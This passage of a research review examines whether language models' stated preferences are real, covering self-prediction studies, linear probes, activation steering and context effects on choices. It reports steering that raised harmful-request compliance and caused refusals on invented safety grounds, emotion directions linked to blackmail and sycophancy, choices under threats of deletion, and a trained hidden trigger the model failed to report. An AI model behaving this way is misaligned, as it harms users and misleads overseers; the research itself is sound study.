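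An attempted replication by Wang and colleagues failed. They trained Gemma to choose riskily only when the prompt contained a trigger, and safely otherwise. The model followed this rule almost perfectly in new examples, but when asked whether it had such a trigger, it did worse than it had before training. Ordinary preferences may often be conditional too. When Trhlik and colleagues changed the setting from a bare question to a news article or a school essay, models often changed which countries they favoured.

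### Why ordinary preferences may be different

A trained-in preference comes from many examples that all teach the same thing, whereas an assistant's ordinary preferences come from a vast amount of text and several later stages of training. In those later stages, developers may shape what the assistant says about itself separately from what it does. For example, a model can learn to endorse fairness while still making stereotyped choices.

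Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested ordinary self-reports on nine sets of behavioural tests, with 12 model versions from six developers. They measured how often a model did something under various conditions, such as how often it gave up a correct answer under pressure in each of many exam subjects. They then asked for predictions of those rates and correlated the predictions with the behaviour. Their controls ask whether a prediction is about this particular model:

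| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, given the same description | .16 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the questions | .28 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the questions | .35 |
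| How other models actually behaved | .53 |

Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. A model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as they fitted its own (.25 against .27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave and add a favourable bias when asked about themselves. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general.

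The researchers also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the gains didn't transfer broadly to other kinds. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before it. This makes it risky to infer from a fine-tuned model how well the original could predict its own behaviour.

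*Looking Inward* (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. The two results may be compatible, because *Looking Inward* concerns properties of a reply to one prompt, which a model can predict by partly working out the reply. But Blandfort and Pawar point out that a rate across many prompts doesn't exist in any single computation.

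Predicting a rate is also harder than stating a preference. A model might consistently prefer one charity and recommend it without knowing how often it gives in to pressure about chemistry. When the researchers asked models to compare two situations instead of estimating a rate, the correlation rose from .04 to .22. Their results are therefore compatible with the close match that Slama and colleagues found between stated preferences and donation advice, but they show that accurate reports of trained-in preferences are a poor guide to the accuracy of self-reports in general.

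### Reading a preference from activations

If a model represents how much it favours something, researchers might be able to read that value without asking a question that could prime it. The usual tool is a linear probe, which predicts a score from a weighted sum of activations:

predicted preference = w · x + b.

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers choose w and b to fit preference scores they already have, then test the probe on items they left out.

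Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. They drew the tasks from a pool of 6,000, including mathematics problems, real user requests and harmful requests. From these choices they fitted a score to each task, then trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the scores from the model's internal activations. They recorded the activations on prompts that contained a single task and no choice, so an earlier preference question couldn't have influenced them.

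On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at .87 for Gemma and .94 for Qwen. A probe might predict the scores just by detecting that a task is mathematics, if the model prefers mathematics tasks. So the researchers also trained the probe with one of the 14 topics left out at a time and tested it on the missing topic. The correlations fell only to .83 for Gemma and .87 for Qwen.

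Even this doesn't fully separate liking a task from recognising what kind of task it is. *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier LessWrong report on the project, included a test on a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Its activations predicted the assistant version's preferences on held-out topics with a score of .63. A small text encoder, which represents only what a text is about, scored .35. A reader objected that this encoder was too weak for a fair comparison, and a larger one then did almost as well as that version of Gemma. Much of the information needed to predict preferences is evidently in the text of the task, though in the later paper both models' probes still beat the larger encoder.

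A better check is to change the preference while keeping the task the same. When Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "You adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about the named subjects closely tracked changes in the model's choices (r = .95). In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to describe an interest or a dislike. For Gemma, the task that matched the interest showed the largest shift of the 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons.

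They also gave Gemma the persona of a cruel man who enjoys causing harm. Under the default persona, the probe scored replies to harmless requests higher than replies to harmful ones. Under the cruel persona, the order reversed, while a probe trained on the text encoder still scored the harmless replies higher. The order reversed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of a reply. In Qwen, or at the end of the user's message, the difference shrank but did not reverse.

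To generalise to a persona, a probe must therefore predict that persona's preferences rather than the default assistant's. The cruel persona's task scores correlated at −.15 with the assistant's, but at +.24 with the predictions of the probe trained on the assistant. The probe did better than repeating the assistant's preferences would have, but its predictions were still weak. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, instead of just prompting it, there was almost no transfer, with correlations of −.10 in one direction and +.05 in the other.

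These results make it harder to use probes to answer the priming objection, because if one sentence about cheese changes the reading, an earlier answer in the session might change it too. A probe read mid-session could therefore detect a preference that the session had just created. To measure a latent preference, researchers have to read the probe in a separate query, as Gilg and colleagues did when they trained it.

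A shared session could still help researchers study how priming works. Suppose a researcher reverses the model's earlier answer in the transcript and its advice then changes. If the probe's reading also changes, the reversed answer has probably altered how the model values the options. If the reading stays the same, the model may simply be keeping its advice consistent with the reversed answer.

### Changing the activations

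A probe can predict preferences from information that the model never uses to choose. Researchers can test causation, as Slama and colleagues suggested, by adding a direction to the activations and seeing whether behaviour changes.

Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. At the strongest setting they report, where the added vector was 6% of the typical size of the activations, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The method also made the cruel persona choose harmless tasks, so the direction doesn't simply make the model act in line with its persona.

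The size of the effect depends on details of the method. The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, using a probe from a later layer. For the paper, the researchers tried several layers and used the one where steering worked best, then chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the main results. Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe had predicted Qwen's preferences more accurately than Gemma's.

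That failure doesn't prove Qwen lacks such a representation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that for truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best changes it. An attempt to steer with a probe's direction may therefore fail simply because it uses the wrong direction.

To help settle the matter, the same intervention should change both stated preferences and behaviour. The evidence for this is patchy. In Gemma, steering along the preference direction changed the model's self-rated willingness on a scale from 1 to 10, but the paper gives this as an example, with ratings of 0 at one extreme and 12 at the other. Both ratings fall outside the scale, which suggests that steering disturbed more than the model's willingness.

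In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered statements made by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters with particular emotions and used its activations to find a direction for each of 171 emotions. They then asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, for all ordered pairs of 64 activities, and computed an Elo rating for each activity. The more an activity activated the "blissful" direction, the higher its rating tended to be (r = .71). For "hostile", the correlation was −.74.

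Adding the blissful direction to half the activities raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile one lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation (r = .85). The researchers derived the directions from stories, so they hadn't fitted them to the preferences they later changed. But the model only said which activity it would prefer and didn't carry any out. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion directions also affect behaviour such as blackmail and sycophancy, which doesn't test whether the model acts on its ranking of these activities.

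The vector that Wang and colleagues trained on risky or safe choices remains the clearest example of a single direction changing both a model's choices and its statements, but that preference was trained in. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) instead derives directions from the choices that Gemma 2 9B already makes between gambles. Asking a model steered this way to describe its attitude to risk would extend the test to a preference that wasn't trained in for the experiment.

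### Side effects and closed models

Steering can change a model's choice without changing its preference. Adding a direction to one task's tokens might make that task more prominent, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every explanation of this kind. Their direction also affects much more than the choice between tasks. Adding it throughout the prompt and reply raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless requests on invented safety grounds.

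The probe also separates true statements from false ones. This may be because the model favours true statements, but the direction could equally represent something broader, such as approval or a sense that a request is acceptable. If so, steering would change both what the model says it likes and what it does, but this would not show that it has a specific preference between two charities.

Outside researchers can't run these tests on the most capable closed models because they don't have access to the activations. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) studied the self-reports of closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but had to look for the mechanism in open Llama and Qwen models. It acknowledges that it can't directly verify whether the same mechanism operates in both. Sofroniew and colleagues could examine Claude because they work at Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat their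 experiment without the company's help. Outsiders can fine-tune some closed models, such as GPT-4o, but this shows only what a model can report about preferences that researchers have trained into it.

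## Must a preference hold across contexts to be real?

The methods described so far mostly change the context to expose agreement that isn't genuine. But a preference could depend on context without being an artefact of the experiment. Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about whether people's preferences depend on context, and their work suggests several possibilities besides priming and a lasting preference.

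### Preferences made up on the spot

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but then priced the riskier one higher. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this every time they chose the safer bet.

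No single ranking of the two bets can produce both answers. Random error can't explain the mismatch either, because reversals in the other direction were much rarer. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, instead of reporting one they already had.

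A language model that constructs its preferences could still pass a test in separate queries. If it constructs its answer the same way each time, it will name the same charity in every new session. It would be more likely to fail if the behavioural task called for a different kind of answer, such as a price for a bet.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) describe another possibility in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, which is that people's values can have an arbitrary starting point and still be sensible relative to each other. They had students turn the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price, say whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then name the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly all the students offered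 more for the better of two wines. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) later found much weaker effects of arbitrary numbers, so the size of the shift is in doubt.

In the earlier equation for behaviour, an arbitrary starting point would change the constant, c, but not the ordering. So priming and a stable preference can both be present in the same data.

### The dispute over personality traits

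Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) started a similar argument about personality. He observed that people's behaviour in one situation rarely correlated above about .30 with their behaviour in another, or with their answers to personality questionnaires. One of his examples was a 1920s study in which Hartshorne and May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another.

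Epstein (1979) replied that a single act is a poor measure of anything, and that averages over many occasions are much more stable. Under the formula for averaging repeated runs, if behaviour in any two situations correlates at .20, averages over 20 situations will correlate at .83 with averages over 20 others. But the same average will correlate at only .41 with behaviour in one new situation. So people could have traits, as Epstein argued, that predict single acts badly, as Mischel argued.

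Mischel and Shoda (1995) later argued that a person's behaviour varies between situations in a stable pattern. In a study at a summer camp, some children reliably became aggressive when other children teased them, and others when an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive on average and still differ in what provoked them. Mischel and Shoda called these "if ... then" patterns and treated them as part of personality.

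A researcher following Epstein would average a language model's choices over many contexts, while one following Mischel and Shoda would measure its choices in each context repeatedly and check whether the differences between contexts reappear. Trhlik and colleagues did roughly the latter when they repeated each comparison between countries 20 times in every setting.

### Acting as the situation requires

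In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) start from appropriateness rather than preferences. They argue that a sense of what is appropriate guides much of what people do, and that what is appropriate differs between friends, family and the office. They model a human decision as "predictive pattern completion", in which the brain samples a likely continuation of what has happened so far, much as a language model does. They offer this as a useful model, not as a description of what people are really like.

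On this account, a model might recommend one charity to a church group and another to a vegan society without a hidden ranking behind either answer. Its behaviour could still be predictable, because the same situation would call for the same response. The account also suggests that a new role or audience should change the model's choice, but swapping the order of two options shouldn't.

An economist could reply that someone with fixed preferences may prefer to behave appropriately, in which case the two accounts predict the same choices. The appropriateness account is also hard to test in practice, because almost any change in behaviour can look appropriate afterwards. To test it, researchers have to say in advance which situations call for the same conduct.

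### What "stable" can mean

Studies of language models often call preferences stable or unstable without separating several different tests:

| What the researcher changes | Example | What a stable result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sending the same prompt 50 times | The answer isn't a coin toss |
| Wording | Paraphrasing, or swapping the order of the options | The original wording didn't determine the answer |
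| Answer format | Adding a neutral option, or asking for an essay | The permitted answers didn't create the preference |
| Persona | Having the model answer as various characters | The preference isn't limited to one character |
| Session | Removing the earlier conversation | Earlier text didn't create the preference |

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. The priming objection concerns only the last test. The experiments that address it most directly ran the same test both in a single session and in separate queries. Most of the evidence on stability concerns the other four.

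### Repetition and rewording

Large models can rank very different things with few contradictions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each of 23 models which event in a pair it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each choice came from an independent query, so a model's earlier answers couldn't prime later ones.

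The researchers checked for contradictions by looking for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains that someone trading with a model with cyclic preferences could repeatedly extract money from the person the model acts for.

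Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a value to each event, using the equation

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an event's average value to the model, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The equation fitted the choices of larger models better, which the researchers take as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow.

The researchers showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked "A" would appear indifferent. But the absence of cycles shows only that a model's answers to one kind of question are consistent with each other. A model that ranked everything one way in a survey and the opposite way when writing an email would produce no cycles in either. The students who valued a keyboard according to their social security numbers would probably have passed this test too.

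Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested repetition and rewording separately. Models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) and a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers offered each payment 50 times and estimated where the model switched from the gamble to the payment. A model that maximised its expected winnings would switch at about 9.5 on this scale, and a cautious one would switch earlier.

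Among 15 OpenAI models, the newer ones generally gave steadier answers. The switching point of the full-size models also moved from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers then gave four recent models 37 rewordings of the question and 31 versions with an extra sentence that shouldn't affect the choice. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's switching point varied by up to 0.86 tokens across rewordings, even without the most variable fifth of them, and by 1.46 depending on whether it saw the payments together or one at a time. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its figures measure spread, so they show the reverse.)

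The steadiness of the other three may have little to do with an attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models work out the expected value, 0.5 × 20 = 10, and compare it with the payment. That calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. In support of this, older models came closer to maximising their winnings when they could see all the payments at once or write out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. Slama and colleagues' models were likewise more consistent at sorting names alphabetically than at ranking them by merit. Stability under rewording is a reasonable requirement for a preference, but answers that don't express a preference can also meet it.

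### Answer format

The answer options given to a model can create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced GPT-4o to favour one country, it again valued some lives above others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time. Khan and colleagues conclude that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

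This result undermines the claim that GPT-4o openly values some nationalities more, but it doesn't show that the forced choices are meaningless. A neutral option gives the model an obviously acceptable answer, and developers have good reason to train models to choose it. The ordering behind the forced choices could still matter in a task that allows no neutral answer, such as deciding which of two aid requests to process first. Researchers would have to test whether the forced choices predict decisions in that task.

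Khan and colleagues also found format effects when they asked five models 180 opinion questions. Changing only the order of the response options, or whether the model replied with a number or with words, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the human averages of different countries. Reversing the scale could therefore change which country a model's opinions appear to resemble most.

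Longer replies raise a similar problem. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas from an existing dataset. In the short version, the model picked an action, and the researchers inferred its preferences from the values the dataset lists for each action. In the long version, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it cared about most. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. Training the models to act as assistants improved the agreement modestly. Preferences from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with those from 5.

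Some of this disagreement may come from measurement. The order of arguments in an essay reflects writing habits as well as values, and GPT-4o had to identify the values in each argument. Some models' long replies to the same prompt weren't very consistent with each other, and that noise lowers any correlation with the short answers. The models were also small, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Still, if people mostly use a model for long replies, its one-word choices may be a poor guide to the values it will express.

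### Characters and roles

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) found more stability when they changed the character the model was playing. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, they gave seven models two questionnaires about morals and values, each combined with 200 random personas that differed in age, religion, occupation, country and other respects. On average, about 60% of the answers to a question were the same one of six options across personas. The models' ranking of values with personas also correlated at .90 to .98 with their ranking without one.

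The researchers repeated the test with two more sets of 200 personas, and the average answers from the different sets correlated at over .99. Two large random sets contain similar mixtures of people, so their averages would agree even if every answer depended entirely on the persona. The concentration of individual answers is therefore better evidence that the models have default values.

Those defaults don't cover every value. Answers about harm and fairness changed least, but in a smaller analysis of three models, religion had a large effect on how much the character valued tradition. The average score ranged from 2.48 for non-religious characters to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Lee and colleagues think alignment training may have made the values developers care about most harder to change than others. They add that some of the shifts may simply reproduce stereotypes about religious people.

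A small change of role can matter more than a detailed persona. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open models play the dictator game, in which Player A divides a sum of money and Player B has no say. Most models offered close to half, and the size of the sum made almost no difference. But Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% when the prompt had it advise Player A, and offered about 46% when it played Player A itself. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended about 6% as an adviser and offered 29% or 51% as a player, depending on the wording. Presenting the division as a currency exchange also made models more selfish, while personas had a more limited effect.

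Cook and colleagues describe these preferences as structured but malleable. But an adviser's job is to serve the client, so a model could recommend keeping the money and still prefer an equal split for itself. The apparent instability may be an appropriate response to a different job. This explanation works less well for Khan and colleagues' experiment on job applications. Their models' preferences between cover letters changed on three of six cultural dimensions depending on whether the prompt called the model a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The researchers chose these roles because they expected all three to judge a letter's quality in the same way.

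### When the stakes change

A model's choices can stay steady when a question is reworded but shift when the decision itself changes. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of their gamble from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had barely reacted to rewording, went from neutral to giving up about 8% of the expected value for certainty. Claude Sonnet 5 went from about 10% to 24%. People also tend to become more cautious as stakes rise, so this could be a coherent preference, but a test with small sums wouldn't reveal it.

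Five of the nine models also chose differently depending on who benefited. Kimi K3 switched to the certain payment at 9.60 tokens when the tokens were its own and at 7.76 when it was deciding for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in both cases. A designer who wants an assistant to be careful with other people's money might reasonably prefer Kimi K3's behaviour, even though it is less consistent.

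Sometimes a new context changes what an answer means. In one scenario, a model could accept the right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. Opus 5 took the 14, which scores as extreme caution on the study's measure. But Opus 5 wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. If it didn't want more autonomy, its refusal to gamble for it wasn't caution.

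The researchers found that stability depended on how clearly a scenario called for one rule. When a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, rewording hardly moved the switching point (by 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale), even though the models weren't maximising expected value. When the scenario left open whether to maximise a number or show restraint, the switching point moved by 0.15 to 0.24 in three cases built to test this. This fits the idea of appropriateness quite well, because the model becomes less predictable and more sensitive to small cues when it is unclear what the situation requires.

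*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested whether models respond sensibly to threats against themselves. The researchers told eight models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise their points. In five categories, choosing 3 earned the most points but brought a penalty, such as deletion or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. Each prompt was a single call with no earlier conversation. The researchers classed only five of the 48 combinations of model and category as showing a coherent trade-off, and 26 as showing none.

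These numbers probably understate how orderly the choices were. Claude Opus 4.1's choices didn't change with severity in four of the six categories. The study counts this as a lack of preference structure, but a model that always follows the instruction to maximise points is consistent. The two coherent classes also required the share of 3s to move in one direction at every step, and with only 50 samples per step, chance alone could produce a move in the wrong direction. GPT-4o's response to deletion changed by the maximum possible amount between levels of severity, yet the study classed it as weak because the pattern was irregular. The results do show that sensitivity to one threat predicts little about sensitivity to another, which is similar to Mischel's point about people.

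### Three views of what counts

On one view, a tendency must survive a change of context to count as a preference, or at least to deserve an evaluator's attention. Khan and Kocielnik and their colleagues lean this way. An evaluator can test a model in only a few settings, but users will put it in thousands. If a harmless change of format removes a tendency, the test gives no basis for predicting how the model will behave elsewhere.

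Someone who holds this view would want the preference and the behaviour measured in separate queries, with different wording and formats, and in settings chosen before the researchers saw any results. Slama and colleagues' finding on donation advice only partly meets this standard, because the two queries were separate but the prompts were very similar. It is hard to decide which changes shouldn't affect a preference. A strict version of the test would also disqualify many human preferences, including those of people who chose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other.

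A second view starts from the fact that a deployed model always acts in some context. A bare survey question isn't neutral ground. It is an unusual context that few users ever create. If a model reliably gives worse advice in one setting, the people in that setting get worse advice, whatever it does elsewhere. What matters is then

average behaviour in use = sum over contexts of (share of conversations × behaviour in that context).

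A primed result can still be unimportant if the prime is rare. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, models gave way to the user on 55% of dilemmas without a questionnaire and on 0% after one about independent judgement. If one conversation in a thousand contained such a questionnaire, the average would fall only from 55% to about 54.9%. But an agent working on a long task often writes down its plans and then acts with them in view. Its earlier statements normally influence its behaviour, so a same-session test is appropriate.

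Supporters of this view would accept repeated measurements in realistic contexts, weighted by how often those contexts occur. They would also need to show that patterns hold in new cases, for example that a pattern found in some school essays holds in new ones. Otherwise they could not use their observations to predict the next case. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes its test more realistic by having 20 models perform the tasks they choose, so that each choice has a consequence within the conversation.

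A third view holds that preferences belong to the character a context evokes. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, propose describing a chat model as playing a part that the conversation helps to determine. On this view, we can't say what the model prefers without specifying the character. An earlier answer influences later ones because it helps establish which character is speaking, as in the example of the animal lover and the book lover. A preference could stay consistent for as long as the model plays the same character.

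If a context evokes a character with its own preferences, that character's statements and choices should fit together even on subjects the context never mentioned. The same preferences should also return when a researcher evokes the character in a new session by other means. Gilg and colleagues' probe partly supports this, since it reflected some of a cruel persona's preferences as well as the default assistant's. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports similar preferences across all 20 models, which could be because they all play much the same helpful assistant, though shared training text could also explain the similarity.

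Lee and colleagues' results are harder to explain on the third view, because judgements about harm and fairness barely changed with the character. Its supporters can answer that the assistant is still present in every role it plays. But they then need an independent way to tell which character is present, because otherwise no result could count against their view.

An experiment could separate the three views by varying character and setting independently. A researcher would have a model play several characters, each in several settings, and record its choices between the same options. If the choices follow the character from one setting to another, that supports the third view. If they follow the setting regardless of character, that supports the second view's emphasis on context, as well as Leibo and colleagues' account. Any ordering of the options that holds across both characters and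 settings would support the first view.
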